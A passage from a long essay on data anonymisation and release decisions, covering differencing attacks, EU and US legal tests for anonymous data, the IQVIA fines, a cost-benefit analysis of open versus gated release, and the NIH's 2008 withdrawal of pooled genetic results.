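Deletion rests on absence, and its cost is that the owner loses the data as well.

A few coarse totals protect individual records because there are too few figures to determine any one record. If a health ministry publishes only the national number of diabetics by sex and ten-year age group, an enormous number of possible populations would give the same totals, and a stronger computer can't determine which is real. This protection fails as more totals are published. Suppose a company reports that 21 employees earn $1,260,000 in total, and a month later that the remaining 20 earn $1,165,000. Anyone who knows who left can subtract to find that she earned $95,000, which neither total reveals alone.

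The same subtraction works against a service that answers questions about data it doesn't release. A researcher, or an agent that can send thousands of queries overnight, asks for one total that includes a person and another that leaves her out, then subtracts. The service can refuse questions about small groups, but both totals may cover hundreds of people. It can also look for suspicious combinations of questions, but it must anticipate what an attacker could calculate from all the answers together. Adding noise to the answers and keeping to a fixed privacy budget solves this, although the service must stop answering when the budget runs out.

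A secure research environment offers more flexibility. The host approves a researcher and a project, the researcher analyses the records on the host's computers but cannot download them, and staff check the results before releasing them. The US has Federal Statistical Research Data Centers for confidential government data. According to the Census Bureau, the 2026 order still lets outside researchers at these centres use other protective methods, including noise, if they add a disclaimer that their views are their own.

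The checks work well for a short table of averages. It is much harder to check an AI model that a researcher has trained on the records and wants to export, because nobody can tell by reading its weights whether it has memorized a patient's data. Anything the staff approve also becomes an ordinary release, which later attackers can keep and combine with other releases.

| Option | What it rests on | What a stronger attacker could do later | What else could undo it |
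|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Absence of the information | Nothing, unless another source has it | A forgotten backup |
| A few coarse totals | Too few figures to determine a record | Very little | More totals about the same people |
| Differentially private results | A proof, if ε is small | Nothing beyond the limit set by ε | Spending beyond the budget, or theft of the raw data |
| Exact answers to queries | The host's rules about questions | Combine old answers in new ways | Looser rules |
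| Secure research environment | The host's staff and security | Break in, or exploit results that have left | A change of policy, owner or budget |

Secure environments and query services are forms of gated access, in which approved users work with data under controls and do not receive copies they can keep. Gating removes the main condition for retroactive defeat because an attacker has no old copy to attack later. The host can also repair a weakness when it learns of one, for example by adopting post-quantum encryption for its connections before more traffic is at risk, or by blocking a new type of query the same day.

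In exchange, the people in the data depend on how the host behaves for as long as the records exist. A hospital may be careful in 2026 but be sold in 2035 to a company that wants to license its records, or lose the staff who checked results. Rules can also change quickly, as the census order shows. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) describes data users' complaints that the order bypassed the public and expert review that usually precedes such a large change in method. A central store is also an attractive target, and AI makes both break-ins and re-identification easier. One successful theft would release the data without the protections a publisher would have added. The host can limit these risks by keeping only the columns researchers use and deleting the records on a fixed date, neither of which is possible once other people have copies.

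## What the law requires about future attackers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't cover anonymous data. A hospital that publishes an anonymous table therefore largely avoids data protection law, which it would still have to follow if it let researchers use patient records under supervision. This gives publishers a strong reason to call their data anonymous, and the legal definition of anonymous data determines how much they have to consider future attackers.

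Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory passages that precede the regulation's articles, data are anonymous if nobody can identify the people they concern by "means reasonably likely to be used". Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors such as the cost of identification and the time it takes, given the technology available when the data are processed and "technological developments". The recital doesn't specify how far ahead a publisher has to look.

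### The European test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issues common guidance for the EU's national privacy regulators. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 30 October, explain how to apply the test. An attacker identifies someone by distinguishing them from other people in a way that allows different treatment, even without learning their name. The chance of this must be "insignificant" for every person in the dataset, though it doesn't have to be zero. If a table protects 9,999 patients and exposes one, the whole table counts as personal data unless the publisher handles that record separately.

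The publisher also has to decide which potential attackers to consider. The EDPB says these can include rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists, foreign intelligence agencies and criminals, depending on the case. An attacker's means include help they can buy. In one EDPB example, a business partner can't carry out an attack itself but could easily hire someone who can, so the attack counts as one of its means. The same reasoning would apply to a neighbour who can rent an AI agent for a few dollars.

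The publisher can assess these people in two ways. In the contextual approach, it examines what each of them could realistically do, and risks overlooking somebody's abilities. In the simplified approach, it ignores their differences and asks whether anyone with the right data and tools could identify a person. This may lead it to treat anonymous data as personal, which is the safer mistake. The EDPB suggests starting with the simplified approach, then using the contextual one to check whether the attacks identified are realistic. For a file on a public website, the two approaches lead to similar conclusions because anyone can download it.

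The EDPB cautions against relying on a lack of motivation to attack data, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and because people sometimes identify others by accident. Publishers often argue that nobody would bother to attack their data, and El Emam's risk formula, for example, includes the chance that someone tries. The EDPB does allow a publisher to weigh an attacker's likely gain against the cost and risk of the attack, so a publisher could argue that nobody will spend $80 to learn a name worth ten cents. This argument weakens as attacks get cheaper.

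The EDPB already considers the cost of most known techniques low, and it expects AI agents to lower it further. Many of these techniques run on ordinary computers. The EDPB says AI may also reduce the time attackers need to gather scattered public information, which has often been their main obstacle.

### Three criteria

The EDPB gives publishers three criteria for testing a dataset:

- No Record Isolation: no combination of values in the data belongs to only one person. The phone records in which four points singled out 95% of people would fail.
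- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere. Answers to an opinion survey would probably pass if they contained no demographic details.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to work out something about a particular person that they couldn't have learned from general knowledge. Suppose a manager sees only the totals from a staff survey, but knows that the whole team took part and that nobody gave the company culture more than three points out of five. The manager then knows that every member of the team is critical of it.

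The publisher can check whether an inference depends on a woman's own data by preparing the release again without her record and seeing whether the inference still works. Differential privacy relies on much the same comparison, so a small ε should help a publisher meet this criterion.

Data that meet all three criteria are safely anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the publisher has to investigate further. An attack can count even if it works against only one person, but the attacker must be confident enough in the result to act on it. A method that gets one employee's salary right doesn't count if the attacker can't tell whose salary it is.

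The publisher can generally check for isolated records using the table alone, so the result won't change after release. Linkage and inference also depend on outside information, so a table that passes those checks in 2026 may fail them in 2031. The EDPB therefore recommends "adequate safety margins" but doesn't quantify them.

One of its examples shows how much can depend on such a margin. A research institute holds a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knew these details about a patient, and knew that she was in the table, could link it to other data about her. The institute allows for a leak, but concludes that nobody likely to obtain the table would know who is in it. This is reasonable for a table behind strong security but would be a poor argument for a public file, because a patient might later write online about taking part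 in the study, and an agent could find the post.

### When anonymous data become identifiable

If the chance of identification is no longer insignificant, the EDPB considers the data personal again. The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data, is then accountable for any further processing. A hospital that still hosts the table would need a legal basis for hosting it or have to take it down. Companies that had downloaded the table and could now identify the patients would have similar duties, but the hospital may not know which companies have copies.

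The EDPB describes periodic reassessment as good practice rather than a duty. It also doesn't expect publishers to repeat assessments they made under its predecessor's 2014 guidance. A dataset can therefore become personal data without its publisher noticing, even though the publisher remains accountable for it.

The GDPR's data breach rules offer people limited help. An organization normally has 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. According to the EDPB, when a security incident makes people identifiable, such as the theft of a list linking patient codes to names, the organization has to check whether these duties apply.

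The law is less clear about what happens when a new AI model makes people in an old public table identifiable. The GDPR defines a breach as a failure of security, but here nobody has broken into a computer or lost a file. A hospital that published such a table might have to remove it but not have to report a breach to the patients, even though they may need to know that strangers can now read their diagnoses.

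### The same data in different hands

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The case arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their identities with codes and sent some of the comments to the auditing company Deloitte. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments.

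The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that coded data are not always personal data for everyone, because the coding may effectively prevent others from identifying the people concerned. But the SRB could identify the commenters when it collected their comments, so it had to tell them who would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies the court's reasoning to the GDPR.

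A file's legal status can therefore change without anyone altering the file, if its holder acquires better tools or someone who already has them obtains it. The EDPB adds that if a holder is likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify people, the data are personal for both. So the ruling helps a hospital that sends coded records to a single well-controlled recipient much more than a hospital that publishes them.

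The EDPB takes a stricter view of contractors. If a company analyses data on behalf of a hospital that can identify the patients, the data are personal for the company too. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* calls this striking, because *SRB* involved data shared with a contractor, although the court couldn't take that into account.

IQVIA, a health data company, held records in France from about 14,000 pharmacies and several thousand doctors. It had obtained permits to process them as personal data, but later used the ruling to argue that they were anonymous. The French regulator, CNIL, rejected this argument because each patient had a unique code, the records were detailed, and someone could combine them with public information. According to CNIL's *Health data* (2026), it fined IQVIA €5 million in May 2026 for violations that included breaking the terms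 of its permits and failing to inform patients.

The Italian regulator fined IQVIA's Italian subsidiary €7 million in September over records of about a million patients. Each patient had a permanent code linked to details such as year of birth, diagnoses, prescriptions and location, according to the official summary, EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*. This allowed patients to be singled out, and potentially re-identified, by reasonably available means. The database also contained directly identifying information about some 3,370 people. To keep using the data, IQVIA must either comply with the law within 120 days or have the doctors anonymize the records. The company has reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

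*Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026) reports that IQVIA kept using old records for some studies after the doctors stopped sending new ones in 2023. A company can therefore be liable for records it stopped collecting years ago. Neither regulator had to consider future attackers, since both found that existing means were enough.

### The proposal to narrow the definition

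In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing the relative view of personal data into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal for a holder who couldn't identify the person, and would not become personal for that holder merely because a later recipient could. The provision on later recipients conflicts with the EDPB's view of onward transfers. Under it, a company could pass on a medical table as non-personal even if the next holder could use a model to identify the patients.

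The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to the change in a joint opinion, partly because of its implications for coded data. In *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, White quotes the EDPS's warning that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

The member states agreed with the critics. They adopted their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White, the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for coding data. Final negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which it had not done by 22 October. The package's changes to the AI Act, including the one on marking AI output, passed separately. Since the member states oppose the new definition, publishers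 can't count on its adoption.

### The American alternative

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, gives hospitals two ways to de-identify records. One, the Safe Harbor rule, requires them to remove 18 listed identifiers, and the list doesn't change when attacks improve. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains, but under US health department guidance, merely knowing about published attack methods doesn't count as actual knowledge.

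This makes the rule predictable and cheap to follow, since a small clinic doesn't need to hire a specialist. But it may also discourage testing. If a hospital gives its table to an AI agent and the agent identifies three patients, the hospital has actual knowledge and can't use Safe Harbor for that table, which it could still have published if it had never run the test.

The other route is expert determination, in which a qualified person must conclude that there is only a very small risk that an anticipated recipient could identify someone, alone or with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. The law sets no expiry date, but some experts limit their approval to a fixed period because technology and available information change. A time limit suits a hospital that sends the same company new records every year, because the hospital needs a new opinion for any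 releases after the period ends. It does much less for records already sent, because according to the guidance, they don't stop being adequately protected just because the period has ended.

HIPAA and the GDPR can also lead to different results for the same records. HIPAA lets a hospital keep a code on each record if the code isn't derived from information about the patient and the hospital keeps the key secret. Permanent patient codes were one of the main reasons the French and Italian regulators decided that IQVIA's records were not anonymous under the GDPR.

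### Whether a sudden jump is foreseeable

The EDPB tells publishers to consider "reasonably foreseeable technological developments". These include a steady fall in the cost of known attacks, since the EDPB predicts one itself. A publisher that releases pseudonymous interviews in 2027 would therefore struggle to argue that cheaper agents were unforeseeable. Law firms are passing the EDPB's warning on to clients. For example, LexBlog's *EDPB guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) is aimed at life sciences companies.

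It is harder to decide whether "foreseeable" covers a sudden discovery, such as the cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 or a model's unexpected ability to recognize authors from a paragraph. Arguably it does, because Recital 26 mentions "technological developments" without requiring them to be foreseeable, and the EDPB's guidelines can't narrow the regulation. A publisher can also know that a discovery may come without predicting which one. If the chance of a sudden break is 5% a year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 79%. That is hardly an "insignificant" risk for a psychiatric history that stays sensitive that long.

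The calculation depends on how many years the publisher has to consider. In 2007, the EDPB's predecessor advised that anyone planning to keep data for ten years should consider whether identification might become possible in the ninth year. A published file has no planned deletion date, because other people decide how long to keep their copies. On this view, the publisher would have to consider at least the years in which the content stays sensitive.

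The main argument against this reading is that very little data would count as anonymous, since some future discovery might make people identifiable in almost any detailed table. Yet the law accepts a small risk of identification, and the EDPB wants people to be able to use anonymous data freely. It would also be unfair to punish a publisher for failing to foresee a discovery as surprising as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was to forecasters.

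The guidelines also provide that anonymous data become personal again when the risk rises. This suggests that the EDPB expects publishers not to foresee some developments, and wants the law to deal with them when they happen. If publishers had to account for every possible discovery before release, data that had properly passed the test would almost never need to change status. Dealing with developments as they happen works for a company that keeps its own data and can delete them or add protection, but it works badly for a published file, since the new duties may never reach the people who hold copies.

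The law is probably best read as requiring a publisher to consider the possibility of a sudden break, but not to predict its date or method. The longer the data stay sensitive and the harder they are to recall, the smaller the yearly risk the publisher should accept. A regulator could apply this standard without banning most releases. It could still allow a table of commuting times that loses its sensitivity within two years, but would have to reject a public collection of genomes protected only by the removal of names.

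A publisher that relies on a narrower reading should at least be able to prove what it knew. The EDPB expects organizations to document how they anonymized and tested their data, and to keep those documents. A dated record of the attacks tried, the models used and the assumed yearly risk would help a regulator judge whether a later attack was a real surprise or a danger the publisher had ignored.

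## Deciding what to release, and acting when a protection fails

The law sets only a minimum. A table can legally count as anonymous and still be unwise to publish, and a hospital can lawfully withhold records that would help patients if more researchers saw them. Whoever decides on a release has to weigh its benefits against harm that may come years later, when nobody can take the copies back.

### The order of the steps

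A publisher can save work by deciding in this order, because an early step may settle the matter:

1. Sort the protection, using the three questions about copies, repairs and lasting sensitivity. Write down what the protection rests on and who would suffer if it failed.
2. Attack the object with the strongest model available, and give the model the outside information that a later attacker might have. If the attack works at a price somebody would pay, the protection has already failed. The publisher should then decide as if every record carried a name.
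3. Compare the protection's lifetime with the sensitivity period, using a pessimistic yearly chance of defeat as well as a likely one.
4. Look for a form that needs no weak attacker, such as a few coarse totals or differentially private results. If it answers most users' questions, publish that and keep the records private.
5. For whatever is left, choose among the five options in the table.

| Choice | What outsiders get | When it makes sense | Can the publisher change its mind? |
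|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | A copy that anyone can keep | Exposure would do little harm, or the content soon stops being sensitive | No |
| Staged release | A small part first, more later | The early stages will show how useful and how risky the rest is | Only about the parts still unpublished |
| Gated access | Use of the records, but no copy | The records are detailed and stay sensitive for decades | Yes, except about results that have already left |
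| Delay | Nothing until a set date or event | Waiting will make the content harmless or answer an open question | Yes |
| Withholding | Nothing | Even a small chance of a leak is too much | Yes, unless it deletes the content |

*A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy* (Narayanan, Huey and Felten, 2015) describes how a company could run a contest like Netflix's in stages. The company first gives everyone either synthetic records or the real records of a small share of customers. It then gives the best contestants more data after they sign an agreement, or lets them upload their programs to its server and receive only the results. If the first stage uses real records, those customers' data is still released openly.

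The same paper praises how a US health agency shares its databases of hospital stays. Applicants take an online course, pay a fee, describe their project and sign a promise not to identify anyone. This is much stricter than letting anyone download the data, but each approved applicant still keeps a copy.

### A worked choice

Suppose a hospital is deciding what to do with a detailed table of patient records. All the numbers here are illustrative. Open release would bring benefits worth 100. Gated access would bring 70, because fewer researchers would use the table. Re-identification would do harm worth 80. The chance of defeat while the records are still sensitive is 60% if the table is open and 5% if it is gated. The expected values are

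open release: 100 − 0.60 × 80 = 52

gated access: 70 − 0.05 × 80 = 66

Gated access is better, although it gives up nearly a third of the benefit. Open release would be better only if 100 − 80p were more than 66, so p, the chance that the protection is defeated, would have to be below 42.5%. If the chance of defeat is 10% a year, the cumulative chance passes 42.5% after a little over five years. So the hospital should publish the table openly only if the records will stop being sensitive by then.

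The best choice also depends on the harm. In the next table, the chances of defeat stay at 60% and 5%, and withholding counts as zero.

| Harm from re-identification | Open release | Gated access | Best choice | Open release would win if its chance of defeat were below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88 | 69 | Open release | Any figure, even 100% |
| 80 | 52 | 66 | Gated access | 42.5% |
| 200 | −20 | 60 | Gated access | 20% |
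| 2,000 | −1,100 | −30 | Withholding | 5% |

Open release is best up to a harm of about 55, gated access is best from there to 1,400, and withholding is best above that. Because the middle range is wide, a hospital that can't say whether the harm is 100 or 1,000 can still choose gated access.

The result is more sensitive to the 70 assumed for the benefit of gated access. If the approval process is so slow that gated access brings only 50, its value falls to 46, below the 52 for open release. The two options are equal when gated access brings 56, so a publisher that prefers it has to run it well enough to keep more than half of the benefit.

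Narayanan and colleagues mention a stricter test that requires a publisher to show that a release would do more good than harm even if someone re-identified every record. The hospital's table passes, since its benefit of 100 exceeds the harm of 80. But the test compares open release only with not releasing the data, and gated access would still have been better.

The calculation adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. Researchers and future patients get the 100, while the 80 falls on the people in the table, so the hospital should ask those people before deciding the exchange is fair. For model weights, the harm to count is the marginal risk, subject to an absolute limit.

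### The value of waiting

The hospital can open a gated table later, but it can't close one that is already public. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies the same asymmetry in the choice between developing wilderness and preserving it. Someone who preserves it can still develop it after learning more about what it is worth. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. A calculation that ignores the chance to learn will leave this value out.

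Suppose the harm in the hospital's case is 50 instead of 80. Open release now looks slightly better than gated access, at 100 − 0.60 × 50 = 70 against 67.5. But suppose the 60% chance of defeat is an average of two equally likely situations: 30% if the outside information an attacker needs never becomes common, and 90% if it does. With two more years of tests, the hospital would learn which situation it is in. If the benefits arrive evenly over ten years, keeping the table gated for those two years loses 6, a fifth of the difference between the benefits of open release (100) and gated access (70).

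| Plan | If the chance of defeat is 30% | If it is 90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open now | 85 | 55 | 70 |
| Gate permanently | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Gate for two years, then decide | 79 | 67.5 | 73.25 |

Waiting is the best plan, although opening the table at once is better than gating it permanently. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning from the net gain from waiting. The value of learning for someone who has chosen to wait is 73.25 − 67.5, or 5.75. The net gain from waiting instead of acting now is 73.25 − 70, or 3.25. The hospital should base its decision on the net gain, because the value of learning leaves out what the hospital loses by delaying.

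In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Releases nearly always meet the first two, but the chance to learn is less certain. Two years of repeated attacks can show how fast the cost of matching records is falling, but they reveal little about whether a genome will stay protected for 80 years. A publisher that delays should write down which test result would change its decision, and by what date, so that the delay doesn't turn into withholding by default.

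Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If the table would have revealed that a common drug damages the kidneys, the patients who took it during the two years can't get their health back. The argument for waiting is strongest when researchers can use the records under controlled access in the meantime.

### The precautionary case

According to Narayanan and colleagues, people in 2015 generally accepted a public data release if the publisher had removed names and similar details, and critics had to prove that the records were still identifiable. The researchers want to reverse this burden of proof for any method without a provable guarantee. The publisher would have to justify an open release, or else limit it to the narrowest group likely to produce the intended benefit.

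Their main reason is that nobody can know the chance of defeat. Their example is the Heritage Health Prize, a contest to predict patients' future health from insurance claims. El Emam's team, which prepared the data, put the probability of re-identifying a person at 0.84%. It assumed, among other things, that an attacker wouldn't know the order of a patient's claims. Narayanan assumed that the attacker knew the year of each visit to a hospital or doctor, and found that up to 12.5% of the patients were vulnerable. The two figures differ by a factor of 15, and both assumptions are plausible. In 2014 a US agency published its 2012 payments to named doctors, and a similar file for the contest years would have made matching easier.

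They also point out that even honest users have no reason to accept a corrected dataset. People install a software update because it protects their own computers, but a researcher gains nothing by replacing an old dataset with a less precise one.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because inaction has risks too. Narayanan and colleagues accept this and propose a weaker version that requires neither proof of zero risk nor a single legal rule for all data. They exempt most open government data, since little of it follows individuals over time. But they believe unlimited public release of personal records will almost never be the best choice.

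### The case for openness

Critics think this gives too little weight to what people lose when data stay closed. Technology Liberation Front's *Jane Yakowitz on How Privacy Regulation Threatens Research Knowledge* (2011), a sympathetic review of the legal scholar's work, quotes her view that society is "at great risk not of privacy threats, but of information obstruction". Yakowitz argues that properly anonymized data have rarely, if ever, caused harm, while research based on such data has benefited many people who will never know it. Keeping data closed is also less likely to draw complaints than an embarrassing re-identification, because people don't know which treatments researchers would have found with better data.

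There is good evidence that access matters. Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, found that as the US Census Bureau's secure research centres spread to more places, economists used more confidential data and published more policy-relevant articles in leading journals. Even researchers who didn't use the data began to work on related topics. The study supports the critics, because it implies that research suffered wherever access was harder. But it also shows that gated access can produce a lot of good research. How much it produces depends on how access is managed, and Sarathy and boyd, in *The Gift of Federal Statistics*, call the process at these same centres "unpredictable, bureaucratic, and inequitable".

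Anonymizing data more thoroughly can be worse than restricting access to it. In Education Week (2014), researchers who had published de-identified records from online courses judged the result fit for release but not for science, because users couldn't tell real findings from side effects of the editing. They expected re-identification to succeed in the long run anyway. Methods with provable privacy guarantees also have drawbacks. The Charles Koch Foundation, which sides with the critics, blames differential privacy for a long delay and a large loss of usefulness in data that Facebook made available for research.

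George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, makes a different objection in *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009). He expects many of the best ideas about genetic data to come from people outside the original field, such as computer scientists, whom an approval committee is most likely to turn away. He also doubts that restricting access keeps the data from spreading, because the more people have access, the more likely one of them is to decide to share it. He would instead make volunteers no promise of anonymity, and accept only those who get full marks on a test of what they are agreeing to.

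This is the most honest form of open release, and it would have avoided the confusion over consent in the Anthropic Interviewer release. But it works only for people who can be asked, and those who volunteer may differ from everyone else. A genome also exposes the volunteer's relatives. Church notes that ethics boards don't normally require the relatives' consent, but thinks researchers will increasingly want it.

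Outsiders also can't scrutinize closed data. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports misogynistic and pornographic material in LAION-400M, a huge collection of pictures and captions used to train AI models. Outsiders could find this material because the collection was public, while most collections of that size stay inside large organizations. The paper therefore calls closing datasets after such an audit "often a step backwards". Similarly, a police force or hospital whose records would show how it treats people has an interest in concluding that privacy forbids their release.

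Withholding customers' records from the public also doesn't stop a company from analysing them, and the company may give access only to researchers who are likely to write favourably about it. Narayanan and colleagues admit that outsiders often can't reproduce research done inside companies. They suggest that companies let visiting researchers rerun experiments, but the company would still decide who visits.

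These objections are stronger reasons to improve gates than to do without them. An independent body can run the gate, with published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal. The burden of proof can also depend on whom the data would expose. A publisher that wants to release other people's diagnoses should have to show that the release will be safe. An institution that wants to withhold records of its own conduct should have to show why totals, redacted files or supervised access for journalists wouldn't be enough.

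### When pooled genetic data stopped being anonymous

In 2008 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had to act on data it had already published. Its public databases contained results from studies that compare the DNA of people with and without a disease. The results showed only how common each genetic variant was in each group, and almost everyone thought they were safe to publish.

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* how to tell whether a given person's DNA is in a mixture, even if that person contributed less than 0.1% of it. They were mainly interested in crime scenes, but a table of group averages is also a mixture, since each member pulls the average for each variant slightly towards their own DNA. In a group of 1,000, the pull is too small to notice at any one place in the genome,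 but someone who already has a person's genetic profile can add up the pulls at thousands of places to tell whether that person is in the group.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly this becomes effective. Suppose the variants occur independently of each other and the attacker knows how common each one is in the general population. With m variants and a group of N people, a member's total will on average exceed an outsider's by about

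√(m / N) standard deviations

For 1,000 people and 100 variants, the result is 0.3, which is too low to distinguish members from outsiders. With 10,000 variants it is 3.2, a level that only about one outsider in 1,300 would reach by chance. With 500,000 it is 22. Real variants are often inherited together, which lowers these figures. If the group consists of patients with a particular disease, a match reveals that the person has it.

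*Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* observed that this could have been predicted from basic statistics, but nobody had recognized it. Like the ciphers of 2026, the tables had been weak from the day they were published.

The NIH removed the pooled results from its public sites on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper appeared. According to an NIH fact sheet (2008), the agency knew of no case of anyone misusing the method on its data. An attacker needed at least 10,000 variants from the target, and hardly anyone outside research could obtain them. The agency acted anyway because it expected the statistics to improve and genetic testing to spread. NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008) describes the removal as one of several "preemptive actions". Elizabeth Nabel, who helped lead the agency's oversight of such data, called the likelihood of a privacy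 violation "quite low" but said the NIH wanted to "err on the side of caution", as Open Access News (2008) reported. Researchers could still apply to use the results. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium in Britain and the Broad Institute in Boston withdrew similar data.

The NIH acknowledged that such results also existed in journals, conference talks and other databases. Johnson, Leslie and O'Donnell (2011), in *Temporal Trends in Results Availability from Genome-Wide Association Studies*, checked 643 published studies to see how much had become harder to get. Of the 144 studies that had offered extensive results, 35 had tightened access by July 2010, but the results of 84 were still available for free or with a journal subscription. By the guideline of the time, 44 of the 643 studies still put participants at some risk. In several cases, a research group had obtained another study's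 results and published large numbers of them itself. Even so, Johnson and colleagues think the restrictions reduced the overall risk.

### The reopening

On 1 November 2018, the NIH (2018) announced that it would make most of these results public again. According to NIH's *Access to Genomic Summary Results*, the agency knew of no case in which anyone other than researchers demonstrating the method had matched a person to a study this way. Other groups had meanwhile built popular public collections of similar data. Results from studies of isolated populations or stigmatized traits could stay restricted.

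When the NIH restricted the data in 2008, it couldn't have known that no attacks would come to light. It chose the option it could reverse, kept the data available to researchers who applied, and reversed the decision when the evidence seemed good enough. This is how Arrow and Fisher would have a decision-maker treat an uncertain and irreversible choice. Some scientists called the restrictions a heavy-handed reaction to a minimal risk as early as 2009. Ten years was probably longer than necessary, because the agency set no review date and the guideline that Johnson and colleagues used, with a limit of 500 variants per study, already existed by 2011.

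The reopening itself is harder to judge. The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence of safety, since people who re-identify patients for profit don't announce it. Companies that sell DNA tests have also made genetic profiles much easier to obtain than in 2008. The NIH's better argument is that a match reveals only that someone belonged to a certain group in a certain study. For a study of height, that does no harm even if the attack always works.

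NIH's *Genomic Summary Results (GSR) Update FAQs* (2019) explains that institutions had until 1 May 2019 to declare an existing study sensitive or ask for more time. If they did neither, the results became public. This was a poor default, because an overworked office that missed the deadline made an irreversible choice by accident. The default should be the option that can be undone, which here was to keep the results from becoming public.

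### Datasets that outlived their retraction

The NIH explained its withdrawal and offered another way to get the data. Two well-known datasets, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M collection of faces and the DukeMTMC videos recorded on Duke University's campus, disappeared from their official sites in 2019 after critics objected to how the images had been collected and how others were using them. Their publishers gave no explanation and offered no other way to get the data. No protection had failed, since the faces were visible all along, but the two cases show how well a publisher can recall a file.

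In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan looked at a fifth of the papers that cited each collection or something made from it. In that sample, papers published in 2020 used DukeMTMC 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M 54 times. If the other papers were similar, the totals for that year would be about 365 and 270. MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two file-sharing archives. The researchers found no copy of the original DukeMTMC, but two collections derived from it still contained its images.

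Most of the later use came through such derived collections. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, by the same team, reports at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its removal. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) reports that 116 of them relied on derived versions. People who used a derived version may never have visited the original site, and so may not have noticed that it was gone.

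Trained models spread the data further. Peng and colleagues found 21 online projects offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. The dataset's licence had allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of the projects released their models under licences that permit commercial use. The original licence had disappeared along with the website, so a careful user could no longer read the terms.

The makers also did not clearly tell people to stop using the data. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the collection because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologized for breaking research ethics rules, but not through any official channel. Peng and colleagues think the resulting confusion contributed to the data's continued use.

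Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have eventually declined. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used it in December 2022, compared with the 21 found earlier. But the two teams may have searched differently, and neither could see what companies do in private.

### What still helps after a failure

The publisher should first stop distributing the file, which keeps it from people who would otherwise download it later, when models are better. Peng and colleagues advise dataset creators to state a retraction explicitly and make it visible wherever copies or derived versions remain. The old page should therefore stay online without the data, giving the reason for the retraction, the date and the licence. Conferences can require researchers to confirm that they haven't used a retracted dataset.

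The publisher also needs a way to reach the people who hold copies. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* calls change notification a missing part of data infrastructure. A publisher can set up a simple form of notification by asking for an e-mail address at download and giving each version of the dataset a permanent identifier. Honest users will then hear about a problem and can delete their copies. The notice should not describe the attack in detail, since some recipients may want to try it.

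The people in the data also need a warning, even where breach notification rules don't require one. It should tell them what a stranger could now learn and what would expose them further, such as discussing the same illness under their own name. Sending it can be difficult. The NIH's databases contained no participants' names, so only the institutions that had run the studies could have written to them. A publisher that removes names should arrange for somebody to keep a secure list of contacts for as long as the content stays sensitive. In case the list is stolen, it should be kept separate from the records and contain only the contacts.

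Laws can limit what people do with exposed information. In *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*, the geneticist Martin Bobrow asks for clear penalties for deliberately re-identifying people. He concedes that a national law won't stop someone in a distant country. But it would deter insurers, police and state agencies at home from using what that person finds, and he thinks there is little risk of harm unless they use it. This is persuasive for genetic data, which are valuable mainly to institutions that make decisions about people. It is less persuasive for a diary or a record of an affair, which a blackmailer can use without involving an institution.

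Banning re-identification itself is riskier than banning the use of re-identified data to refuse someone a job or insurance, because it can keep researchers from reporting weaknesses while secret attackers carry on. An Australian bill proposed making re-identification a crime in late 2016, after people re-identified clinical data published for research. Such a law should at least exempt people who test a dataset and report the result to its publisher.

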